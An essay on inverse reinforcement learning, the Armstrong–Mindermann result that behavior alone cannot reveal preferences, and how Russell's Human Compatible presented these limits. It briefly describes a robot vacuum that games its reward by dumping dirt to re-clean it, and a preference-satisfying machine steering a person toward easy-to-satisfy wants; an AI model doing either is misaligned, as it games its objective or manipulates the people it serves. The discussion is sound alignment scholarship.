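# How popular accounts of inverse reinforcement learning handled the limits on inferring human preferences

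## Learning what people want by watching them

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods in artificial intelligence for inferring what someone wants from what they do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998 with animals and skilled performers in mind. About fifteen years later he began to think of it as a way for machines to learn what people value. This second use brought the idea to general audiences, who met it between 2017 and 2021 in a TED talk, two books, a series of BBC lectures and several magazine articles. In the same period, the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that an observer cannot determine what a person wants from their behavior without assuming something about how the person falls short of rationality.

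### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Suppose a woman can get to work by bicycle or by bus, and someone writes down a number for each combination of weather and choice: 5 for cycling on a dry day, 3 for the bus on a dry day, minus 4 for cycling in the rain, and 2 for the bus in the rain. That table is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation and action. Researchers use reward functions to represent what an agent wants, where an agent is anything that perceives and acts. Her policy is a full description of what she does in every situation, which here means cycling when it is dry and taking the bus when it rains. Anyone who follows her for long enough can write down the policy, but they can't see the numbers in the table.

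In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, such as the score in a video game. The program tries out actions, and the ones that raise the score become more likely. IRL starts with behavior, such as the woman cycling on dry days and riding the bus on wet ones, and searches for a reward function that would make those choices the best ones for her. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who did his doctorate at Berkeley with Russell as one of his advisers, explained the difference on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk. He said that IRL takes in a sequence of actions and produces a reward function, which is the reverse of planning.

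People constantly make inferences of this kind. In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell gave the example of someone who walks up to a cash machine, presses some buttons and takes the money. An onlooker sees a person getting cash. If the person then steps back and repeats this, the onlooker starts to wonder. The onlooker then notices someone with a camera and concludes that the person is an actor in a film. Russell was describing the Bayesian form of IRL, in which the observer starts with a probability for each possible goal (a prior) and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in.

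But many other sets of numbers would fit the commuter's behaviour equally well. Multiplying all her numbers by ten shouldn't change what she does, and neither would raising the value of the bus in the rain from 2 to 200. Even a table of zeros fits, because if nothing matters to her, cycling in the dry and taking the bus in the wet is as good as any other habit. These differences matter when a machine has to act for her in a situation nobody has observed, such as deciding how much of her money to spend on a taxi when the buses are on strike.

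Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, met this problem in the first algorithms for the task. They worked with Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Given a policy π, they characterized every reward function under which that policy is optimal. The condition is that no single departure from the policy would ever pay:

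Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and every action a,

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect, with later rewards usually counting for a little less, if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. The all-zero reward function passes this test for every policy there is. Ng and Russell called the trouble degeneracy and treated it as a key issue in all three of their algorithms, two of which need the entire policy while the third makes do with a finite set of observed trajectories. Their remedy was a rule of thumb. Among the reward functions that pass, pick one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This makes the problem quick to solve, but it is a way of choosing among candidates, and the behavior itself does not favor the winner.

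All of that holds for a person who never makes a mistake, since the algorithms of 2000 assume that the observed behavior is optimal. Later versions relaxed this assumption. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reviews two of them, from 2007 and 2008, in which the person is "noisily expert", meaning that the probability of an action, or of a whole course of action, grows exponentially with its value. Such a noisily rational person chooses better options more often than worse ones and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The commuter will occasionally set off by bicycle in a drizzle, but almost never in a storm. This is much more realistic than assuming perfection, but it is still an assumption that the designer fixes before observing any behavior.

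### From crickets to human values

Russell set out the problem in a three-page conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Part of the motivation was biological. A scientist who wants to explain an animal's movements as good solutions to some problem must first find out what the problem is, because the animal's reward function can't be observed directly. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of Russell's later book, retells one of his illustrations, in which a researcher watches a cricket walk over various terrains to understand and copy its behavior. The 2000 paper listed two uses for the method, learning a skill from a demonstrator and working out what reward function a natural system is optimizing.

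The assumption of optimal behavior causes few problems for those purposes. Evolution has tuned the gait of insects over a very long time, and anyone who wants a robot to learn a skill will look for a skilled demonstrator. Neither use requires inferring what an ordinary, muddled person cares about.

That demand came from a worry about the foundations of the field. Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model": people specify an objective, and the machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve it. He told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that around 2013 it struck him that this approach was wrong. While machines are stupid, people can reset them and correct the objective. But if a machine more intelligent than its makers had the wrong objective, they would in effect be playing chess against it, and they would lose. Wrong objectives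 are also easy to write. Russell's textbook describes a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up repeatedly.

Russell took the next step in 2014, while on sabbatical in Paris, according to a Quanta Magazine profile. He was on the metro, learning his tenor part for a choir, when it occurred to him that the purpose of AI had to be something like the overall quality of human experience. That left the question of how a machine could know what improves it. Some months later, at a meeting on AI governance at the German foreign ministry, he discussed IRL with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher known for his thought experiment about a machine that turns the world into paper clips. Russell recalled thinking that if computers do not know what people prefer, "they could do some kind of inverse reinforcement learning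 to learn more."

Learning preferences from behavior is attractive because no one can write out a complete list of what people care about, with all the exceptions and the right weights, but there is an enormous amount of human behavior to learn from. Russell also defines behavior very broadly. He told the Future of Life Institute that it includes spoken requests, a refusal to answer a question, and everything people have ever written, filmed or broadcast.

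### Machines that start out unsure

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in the obvious way to use IRL here, which is to have a robot watch people, infer their reward function and then maximize it. One is easy to fix. A robot that watches someone in the morning will infer a desire for coffee, and if it adopts that desire as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. Instead, the robot should have the fixed aim of getting the person what she wants, and get better at this as it learns.

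The other flaw is that standard IRL assumes the person doesn't know a machine is watching her. Someone who knows that a robot is trying to learn from her will teach it by explaining things, pointing out where the spare coffee is and answering questions, even though none of this is an efficient way to make a cup of coffee.

Their alternative was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing them at the start. Russell now calls it an assistance game, while Hadfield-Menell keeps the older name for the simplest case within a wider class. The model has two players, a human and a robot. At each step, both see the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward, which the human's reward function determines. Only the human knows that function. The robot starts with a prior over possible reward functions and updates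 it as it watches the human act.

An example from the 2016 paper shows why teaching matters. A person needs paperclips and staples. She goes first and can make two items. The robot, which does not know how she values them, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51, she does best on her own turn by making two staples, worth 1.02. A robot running ordinary IRL that starts by treating every split of values as equally likely would conclude that she prefers staples, but not know by how much. It would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead made one of each, she would lose 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot would conclude that she was indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore has a reason to choose the slightly worse action, because it gives the robot more useful information and she gains from what the robot learns.

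An assistance game can therefore extract more information from behavior than passive observation can, but it still relies on an idealized human. In the basic version, she knows her own reward function exactly, and in the theory's ideal pair of policies she plays her part without error. Hadfield-Menell remarked on AXRP that designers cannot choose the human's policy, since biology, training and upbringing limit it. He called assistance games first and foremost an analytical tool, and said that building today's systems as solutions to such games would not by itself do much to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Russell mentions in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that researchers have extended the model to people who are imperfectly rational and to people who do not know their own preferences. Each extension requires researchers to specify how the person is imperfect, and the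 2018 result bears on that specification.

Russell condensed the approach for general readers into three principles, which he published in his book *Human Compatible* and repeats in the essay. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." The safety argument depends mostly on the second principle, which is usually explained with the off-switch game. In that game, the machine can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide. As long as it is uncertain what she wants and can rely on her to choose in line with her preferences, it does at least as well by letting her decide.

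The third principle is the one that relies on IRL. It identifies where the information comes from but does not specify how much there is.

### The order of events

What a popular account could have told its readers depends on when it appeared.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1998 | Russell poses the inverse problem |
| 2000 | Ng and Russell publish the first algorithms |
| 2016 | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define cooperative inverse reinforcement learning |
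| 2017 | Russell gives his TED talk |
| December 2017 | Armstrong and Mindermann post the first preprint of their result |
| December 2018 | Their paper appears at a conference |
| October 2019 | Russell publishes *Human Compatible* |
| 2020 | The writer Brian Christian publishes *The Alignment Problem* |
| 2021 | Russell gives the BBC's Reith Lectures |

The TED talk came before the preprint, so it can't be faulted for omitting the result. *Human Compatible* came out almost two years after the preprint and ten months after the conference paper, and Christian's book and the Reith Lectures came later still. But Ng and Russell had already described degeneracy in print in 2000. Russell, who did the most to bring the method to the public, was thus one of the two people who first wrote about the many reward functions behind a single policy.

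Few people in those audiences would read a conference paper on Markov decision processes, so they relied on the talks, books and articles. What did people without mathematical training learn from them about what behavior can and cannot reveal?

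## What the 2018 result proves and what it does not

Behavior fails to fully determine a reward function in three ways, which differ in how much harm they do and in whether more observation would help. The 2018 result concerns the one that more observation can't resolve.

### Three kinds of ambiguity

Multiplying every number in the commuter's table by ten, or adding three to each, changes neither her behavior nor her preferences, because the numbers matter only for how they rank her options. A machine working from the altered table would do the same things for her. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) follow Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh in calling this representational unidentifiability, and they see no problem in it.

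An inflated value for the bus in the rain is more serious, since it could mislead a machine that has to act for her in a new situation. Watching her in such situations helps. If the fare goes up, or the bus stops a mile from her office, her choices will show how much the ride is worth to her. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity experimental unidentifiability, and an observer can resolve it by watching a rational person in a wide enough range of environments. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Haoyang Cao and colleagues with showing in 2021 that watching one kind of noisily rational person in several environments reduces the ambiguity.

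If the observer assumes perfect rationality, even this doesn't rule out the all-zero table, which Ng and Russell had already noticed. Assuming a little noise rules it out, because a noisily rational person with no preferences would choose at random, and the commuter doesn't.

Both solutions rely on knowing how a person's preferences lead to her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann added the case in which the observer doesn't know this. People depart from rationality in systematic ways. They are overconfident, give losses too much weight, forget things, and give in to temptations they had planned to resist. An observer who sees an odd choice can explain it as an unusual taste or as a mistake, and can explain the next hundred observations in the same two ways.

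### A theorem with a one-line proof

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word planner for the process, rational or not, that turns a person's reward function into behavior. In symbols,

π = p(R),

where R is the reward function, p is the planner and π is the policy. The planner contains all of the person's biases and all of her good sense. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is thus a joint hypothesis about what she wants and how she acts on it. The pair is compatible with her behavior if running p on R yields the policy she actually follows.

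The 2018 result assumes that the machine already has all the information it could get by observing a person. This includes her whole policy, even what she would do in situations that have never come up, and how the world responds to her actions. The machine can already predict her behavior perfectly, so more observation would add nothing. The remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

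In Theorem 1, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that outputs π no matter which reward function it receives. They also prove that any planner capable of producing π does so for at least one reward function. Both proofs are trivial, as they say, but the theorem means that complete knowledge of someone's behavior rules out no reward functions and only those planners that could never have produced the behavior.

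Bayesian methods need the same missing ingredient. To work out how strongly a policy supports a reward function, the observer has to average over the planners the person might have:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p.

The term P(p) is the probability the observer gives each planner before seeing any behavior. Without it, the left-hand side is undefined. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that you can't derive an "ought" from an "is" without some further premise. Here "is" refers to what a person does, and "ought" to what a machine should do for her.

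Take a man who eats a slice of cake every evening. At least four accounts of him fit.

| Explanation | What he wants | How he acts on it | What would help him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake lover | Eating is worth 1, skipping 0 | Picks the best option | More cake |
| Weak-willed dieter | Eating is worth 0, skipping 1 | Picks the best option until he sees cake | A kitchen without cake |
| Self-defeating cake hater | Eating is worth −1, skipping 0 | Picks the worst option every time | No cake |
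| Man with no preferences | Both are worth 0 | Eats cake whatever he wants | Nothing |

What the man says can't settle which account is right, because speaking is also behavior and each account can be extended to cover it. Suppose he says that he wishes he could stop. If he is a dieter, he means it. But he could also be a cake lover who likes making such remarks, a cake hater who makes them because he hates making them, or a man with no preferences who says it as he does everything else. The dieter is obviously the likeliest of these, but it is hard to say why the others are silly without appealing to something other than the man's behavior.

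How badly could a machine go wrong if it had to act without knowing which account is true? Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines that receive a corrupted reward signal. Regret is the gap between the best total reward available and the total a policy actually earns. The bound says that whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible:

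max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

A single choice shows where the half comes from. The machine either serves the man cake or withholds it, and each option is worth something between −1 and 1 to him. The worst outcome is to pick an option worth −1 when the other was worth 1, which is a regret of 2. A machine that always serves cake, or always withholds it, risks that outcome. If the machine has a complete record of the man's behavior but no idea how he plans, its safest course is to toss a coin. When one option is worth 1 and the other −1, a coin toss yields 0 on average where 1 was available, so the regret is 1, half of the maximum. Any other odds give a higher regret under one of the two ways of assigning those values.

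A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, pointed out that Everitt's team had already proved the bound, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to put less weight on it. The reviewer thought their real contribution was showing that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help.

### Why simplicity does not help

Theorem 1 by itself would not be a major concern. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of observations, and science still works because scientists prefer simple rules to contrived ones, a preference called Occam's razor. A planner that makes a man eat cake regardless of what he wants looks contrived, so one would expect Occam's razor to rule it out.

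To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann needed a measure of simplicity. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object in question. They then looked at three "degenerate" pairs, and their Lemma 6 shows that all three are compatible with any policy π:

- An indifferent planner that outputs π whatever the reward function, together with a reward of zero everywhere.
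- A greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else.
- An anti-greedy planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, together with the negative of that reward function.

In the cake example, these are the man with no preferences, the cake lover and the cake hater. The weak-willed dieter is not among them. Describing him takes longer, because the description must include when and how often his resolve fails and how much worse off that leaves him.

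According to Proposition 7, the three degenerate pairs are among the simplest pairs that fit. In the simplest compatible pair, running the planner on the reward function takes one instruction and gives π. A planner that ignores its input and always returns this π, combined with a reward of zero, is the indifferent pair. Its program is only a few instructions longer than the simplest pair's. Similar steps give the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. So however simple the true account of a person is, three useless accounts are almost as simple or simpler.

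Proposition 8 concerns the pair that a sensible human judge would endorse. Put a minus sign in front of its reward function, and let the planner flip the sign back before it starts work. If −p is the planner defined by −p(R) = p(−R), then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

The new pair predicts the same behavior and adds only two minus signs. In this version, the dieter is a man who loves cake, mistakenly tries to avoid it, and eats it only through weakness of will. A machine that adopted this version would steadily work against what the man wants, and neither his behavior nor the length of the explanation would provide much reason to reject it.

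Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann considered counting a program's running time as well as its length. The indifferent pair still counts as simple because its planner never uses the reward function, and the other two do as well if planners can access the code that computes the rewards. Looking only for a simple reward function fails because the simplest one is zero everywhere. Looking only for a simple planner allows the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but one can get around this by dividing the possible situations into two groups and using one degenerate pair in each.

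These propositions hold only for some programming languages, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. One could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character and everything else is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as flipping a sign or picking a maximum take little code. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language. Still, a language that made the right account of human wants very short would have that account built into it, so choosing it would mean supplying the answer by hand.

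### The conjecture, and the objection to it

By Propositions 7 and 8, the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but the sensible pair might still be the very simplest. In that case, a strict enough preference for simplicity would select it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is not close to minimal complexity (Conjecture 9), and they argue for this but do not prove it.

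One of their three reasons is that human irrationality is intricate. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of participants' social security numbers affected how much the participants were willing to pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner would have to include how strong that effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. In effect, the sensible pair contains a description of how far the person falls short in every situation, while for the degenerate pairs this description is empty or the same everywhere.

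Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people in 1974 about a well-known puzzle over risky choices, they disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So a sensible account of what the cake eater wants and how he chooses would include information about whoever had judged him, and that information isn't in his behavior. Their last reason is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple route from behavior to preferences and haven't found one.

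A strong objection is that the three reasons show only that the sensible pair is complex, while the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest description of the behavior. Human behavior is itself extremely complex, and perhaps the shortest way to describe everything a person does is to write down what they want and how they plan, and then run the program. If so, anyone building a degenerate pair would have to start from the sensible one and add to it, and Occam's razor would select the sensible pair after all. Physicists similarly divide events into laws and starting conditions. They could easily construct contrived divisions that fit every observation, yet few people conclude that simplicity is a poor guide to the laws of nature.

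One reply is that a physicist who could predict everything would have little left to find out, but predicting the man perfectly still wouldn't settle whether a machine should buy him cake. No one has found a short procedure for identifying a person's mistakes from behavior, but as the objection makes clear, this is weak evidence for the conjecture, which remains open. The conference reviewer had a related complaint about an earlier draft, in which Armstrong and Mindermann formally derived the claim from an assumption the reviewer considered strong and unjustified. Their explanation satisfied the reviewer, and they call the claim a conjecture in the later text.

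The reviewer also asked how large the constants are, which matters for the reversed pair. Under the usual formal version of the razor, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's initial probability. If the two minus signs add two bits, the reversed dieter starts with a quarter of the real dieter's probability, which is alarming, but if they add thirty bits, he starts with about a billionth of it. The paper gives no figure for the constants.

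Even if the objection succeeded completely, Theorem 1 would stand, and behavior alone would still fit every reward function. The razor is an assumption that the observer adds. But the observer would then need only a general preference for simplicity, which is much easier to supply than a theory of human error.

### How people read one another

People judge what others want all the time, as Russell also remarks in *Human Compatible*, and different people often reach the same judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann raise this point because their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. They conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, about what counts as a person's error or true preference. They call these assumptions normative, and observation alone cannot supply them. Someone who sees the man sigh over his plate and decides that he is a dieter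 has assumed, at least, that a sigh over food expresses regret.

A poker example shows what a normative assumption can do. Alice holds a full house, and only one unlikely hand could beat her, but her opponent Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls. She may want money and expect to win, based on the odds from the cards. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win a large pot, and expect to lose, based on his manner. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how she reaches the decision. If she estimates the odds from the cards and calls when they are good, she wants the money. This works only if the observer can tell which part of her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner, which requires further assumptions.

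Normative assumptions also determine what counts as manipulation. Suppose a machine shows someone a manipulative advertisement and she buys the product. Her behavior fits equally well with the theory that she wanted the product and the theory that the advertisement overrode what she wanted. Under the first theory, a machine that is built to satisfy her preferences and can influence her can do better by steering her toward wants that are easy to satisfy.

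The result rules out learning what people want from data alone, but it doesn't prove that machines can't learn it at all. Armstrong and Mindermann write that the result is "no reason for despair", and they hope that a few minimal assumptions about planners and rewards, combined with enough data, will make such learning possible.

The result also does not affect every use of IRL. If the aim is to copy a skill, all four accounts of the cake eater are equally good, because they predict the same actions. Another reviewer made roughly this point, noting that ambiguity in the reward function was well known and that existing methods performed acceptably despite it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that a model behind Google Maps learned travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes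 by 16 to 24 percent, in what they believe is the largest published application of IRL. Drivers mostly know how to get where they are going, so treating their choices as sensible does little harm. Rawat and Rust also point out that economists who estimate preferences from choices make the same assumption that people maximize a reward, and face the same problem that several reward functions can fit one pattern of behavior.

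### How good does the assumption have to be?

If designers have to supply a model of human error, it matters whether a roughly correct one is good enough. A model is misspecified when it differs from how people actually choose, and every current model is misspecified to some degree. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied how far the inferred reward function can be from the true one when the model is misspecified. They measured the distance on a scale from 0, where both functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite.

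Some of their bleaker results concern small errors in the model. Most models include a discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. If the assumed rate is wrong by any amount, the distance is not guaranteed to stay below 0.5, which is a very large error. Suppose we add to someone's reward function a bonus for entering a certain situation and a penalty for leaving it, chosen so that they cancel exactly at her discount rate. Her behavior stays the same no matter how big the bonus is. At any other rate they don't quite cancel, and if the bonus is big enough, the remainder outweighs everything else she cares about. The same thing happens if the model is slightly wrong about how actions lead to outcomes. But misjudging how noisy a person's choices are does no harm, because it only rescales the rewards.

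These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, many of which are bizarre. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidates might avoid some of these problems, provided the candidates still include the true reward function.

Simulation results are more hopeful. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, gave artificial people biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. An observer then inferred their rewards in small random worlds, on an icy grid with holes, and on a simulated road. When the observer knew the bias, biased behavior often revealed more about the rewards than perfectly rational behavior did. In the random worlds, every bias had this effect at some strength, except one modeled on loss aversion.

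In the driving example, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars regardless of how much he cared about speed, so the observer learned almost nothing about which of four reward functions he had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if he cared enough about speed and merged if he didn't, so the observer gained about half of the available information.

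When the observer wrongly treated a biased person as noisily rational, its inferences could be worse than its initial guess. An observer that knew the kind of bias but not its exact strength usually did much better. This suggests that approximate models are useful in ordinary cases, even though Skalse and Abate's results rule out a general guarantee.

Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because experiments with real people run into the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. To check whether an algorithm has correctly inferred a volunteer's reward function, the experimenters would have to know that function already, and they could learn it only by making assumptions about the volunteer's irrationality. In a simulation, they know the reward function because they wrote it.

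In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) prove that when people's discounting is steep at first and flatter later, their behavior does not in general contain enough information to identify the best policy, even if the model of how they choose is correct. Such discounting fits human choices better than the constant rate that most algorithms assume. In their example, joining a gym, working out and benefiting later have rewards of −1, −16 and 30 in successive steps, and a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t. At the outset the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person joins. Once she has joined, the workout is immediate and the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home. It isn't obvious what "best" should mean here, because deciding whether to follow her preferences before or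 after joining requires a normative assumption.

Two papers from May 2026 try to relax the assumption that the person is already good at what she does. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out what she likes. If the observer assumes only that her average shortfall shrinks to zero over time, he can learn which action she prefers in each situation but nothing reliable about how she ranks the rest. Someone who orders the same dish every night may dislike everything else on the menu, or may like it all equally. If the observer assumes instead that her choices settle into noisy rationality, he can recover the values of all the options, up to a constant. The extra information comes from his assumption about her errors, not from her behavior.

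*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far their performance falls short of the best possible. Each demonstrator rules out some reward functions. If the demonstrators are varied enough, the remaining set can be close to the one a flawless demonstrator would leave, even if no demonstrator performs well. However, the limits have to come from outside the demonstrations, and the guarantees assume that they are correct. A reward function that is the same everywhere also stays in the set unless the designers add another rule to exclude it, a problem Ng and Russell described in 2000.

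### Five levels of disclosure

Writers who explain IRL to general readers can choose how much of this to convey, and several true statements on the subject sound alike. "People are irrational" describes people, and "this makes inference hard" describes the difficulty of the task, but a reader would not learn from either that something other than data is missing. It is therefore useful to sort accounts by level of disclosure, meaning how much of the limit the writer explains to readers.

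| Level | What the account tells its readers | How it might put it for the cake eater |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about the limit | "The machine sees him eat cake and learns that he likes it." |
| 1 | People are irrational | "He may eat cake against his better judgment." |
| 2 | Irrationality makes inference hard | "That makes it hard to tell what he wants." |
| 3 | Someone must supply an assumption about the irrationality | "To tell, the machine needs a theory of how he goes wrong." |
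| 4 | No amount of behavior can supply that assumption | "Watching him forever would not provide the theory." |

Readers of a level 2 account can reasonably expect more data and better algorithms to solve the problem, as they usually do in machine learning. Readers of a level 3 account learn that the machine needs a model of human error, but they may suppose that it can learn this model from the same observations as everything else, and only a level 4 account rules out that possibility. Writers could reach level 3 well before December 2017, because anyone who had built an IRL algorithm knew that it needed some model of how people choose.

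An account can also note, without mentioning irrationality, that many reward functions fit the same behavior. If the person is rational, observing them in new situations can largely resolve this older ambiguity, so noting it doesn't raise an account's position on the scale.

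## What Human Compatible tells its readers

Russell wrote *Human Compatible* for a general audience, although he says in the preface that he also hopes to persuade AI specialists to rethink their assumptions. He first mentions IRL by name on page 191 of the 2019 Viking edition, after warning several times that people are not rational. Most of the elements of the 2018 result appear somewhere in the book, but he does not put them together in the passages on learning preferences.

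### Irrational people

On page 26, Russell says that people violate the axioms of rational choice in systematic ways, and that it would be "quite unreasonable" to base a theory of beneficial AI on the assumption that they are rational. He instead assumes that adults have roughly consistent preferences about how their lives might go. He pictures someone watching two films, each showing a possible future life in so much detail that watching it is like living it. She could then say which life she prefers, or that she has no preference.

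This test fills part of the role that Armstrong and Mindermann give to normative assumptions. Under it, her fully informed choice between whole lives shows what she really wants, and any everyday choices that disagree with it are mistakes. But nobody can run the test, as Russell says on page 237, so a machine still has to infer what she would say after the films from her ordinary choices, and to do that it needs to know how the two are related.

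On page 177, Russell explains his third principle, that human behavior is the ultimate source of information about preferences. He assumes that choices are related to preferences in some "possibly very complicated" way, and says the machine must allow for the imperfections that come between them. He ties preferences to choices because, in his view, if a preference made no difference to any real or hypothetical choice a person might make, it would probably be meaningless to say she had it.

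That remark counts against the planner in the one-line proof of Theorem 1, because that planner produces the same behavior whatever the person wants. The theorem still holds, because it is easy to devise a planner that turns any given reward function into the person's actual behavior and turns other reward functions into different behavior. The self-defeating cake hater is an example. His preferences affect his choices, because he would stop eating cake if he began to like it.

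In a passage on irrationality that begins on page 232, Russell imagines a laptop at the limits set by physics, a billion trillion trillion times faster than the fastest computer in the world. Given a year to list every possible sequence of English words, it gets only as far as sequences of eleven words. A human life involves about twenty trillion choices of how to move, so nobody has any idea what a rationally chosen life would be like.

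Russell illustrates the consequences with Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to DeepMind's program AlphaGo. Lee played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat, and in some cases AlphaGo could detect this. Russell says it would be wrong to infer that Lee wanted to lose, because he wanted to win but could not work out the right move. A machine that learns from his play therefore has to understand something about how he thinks, and "cannot assume he is rational."

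Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about economists who infer preferences directly from choices, noting that someone who misses a goal within reach did not necessarily want to miss it. But Russell cannot tell from the moves alone that Lee wanted to win. They also fit a player who wanted to lose and was extremely bad at losing, which is an example of the reversed pair in Proposition 8. Readers dismiss this explanation at once because they already know, apart from the record of the game, that professionals play to win and that people blunder in hard positions. Lee's interviews and the rest of his career would not settle the matter in principle either, since they are behavior too.

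### The rigid beam

Russell opens the chapter "Provably Beneficial AI" by calling its title "an aspiration rather than a promise" (page 184). He then explains why a proof about the real world is only as good as its assumptions. Structural engineers, for example, often assume that a beam never bends. Real beams do bend, but if the calculated forces would bend a real steel beam only slightly, the answer is good enough. It may not be good enough when huge forces squeeze a beam from both ends, because a slight bend can increase the sideways forces, which bend the beam further until it fails. A good engineer recognizes such cases and redoes the analysis with a flexible beam.

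The proofs in the chapter mostly assume a rational human. On page 189 Russell compares this to an engineer's assumption that a beam is rigid, but says it is "probably much worse," because people are not even close to rational. He reports that some of the insights still hold if people make random errors, but says it is far from clear what happens with the complexities of real people. He also says that researchers have very little experience with these assumptions, whereas engineers have a lot of experience with beams.

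The comparison still makes the problem look more manageable than it is. An engineer who gets the stiffness wrong can find out, because the real beam sags more than predicted. If a machine mistakes the weak-willed dieter for a cake lover, his behavior won't reveal the mistake, because he eats the cake either way. By "much worse," Russell means that people are far from rational, whereas the 2018 result is about whether watching them could ever show how far, and in which direction.

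### The guarantee on page 191

Two pages later, Russell sounds more confident. He recalls that in 1997 he and two colleagues who studied animal movement wanted to train a simulated insect, but did not know what reward to give it. Walking downhill to the supermarket, he noticed that the slope and uneven paving changed his gait, and realized that they had the problem backwards. He then tells readers that IRL algorithms are formally guaranteed to work, in the sense that they can learn enough about an entity's preferences to behave "just as successfully" as the entity.

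His note refers to a 2004 paper by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng on apprenticeship learning. Their guarantee is genuine, but it concerns performance. It assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of things the machine can measure. Suppose the commuter cares only about time spent traveling and about getting soaked, so that a month of commuting is worth

w₁ × (hours of travel) + w₂ × (number of soakings),

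where w₁ and w₂ are negative numbers that the machine does not know. Her own habits give her 20 hours of travel and one soaking a month. Any policy that also produces 20 hours and one soaking is worth exactly as much to her, whatever the weights are. A policy that comes close to those totals comes close in value too, provided the weights are not unlimited. So the machine can match her without ever finding out how much she minds the rain.

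This is why the guarantee is compatible with the 2018 result, and also why it is of little use for a machine meant to improve someone's life. A machine that does just as well as the cake eater will serve him cake every evening. That is perfect if he loves cake, but if he is trying to diet, the machine fails as completely as he does.

Russell states the sense in which the algorithms work, so his sentence is accurate. But he does not explain that an algorithm can match a person's performance without learning her preferences, so many readers will take the sentence as a guarantee that IRL learns what people want.

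Russell's main practical example goes beyond the guarantee. On page 192 he describes how Abbeel used demonstrations by expert pilots to teach model helicopters aerobatics. The helicopters flew better than the pilots, who react more slowly and constantly make and correct small mistakes. To improve on a pilot, the algorithm has to treat the wobbles as errors rather than part of the intended maneuver. That assumption is uncontroversial for a helicopter, but it is the same kind of assumption as the one that distinguishes the dieter from the cake lover, and somebody has to supply it along with the demonstrations.

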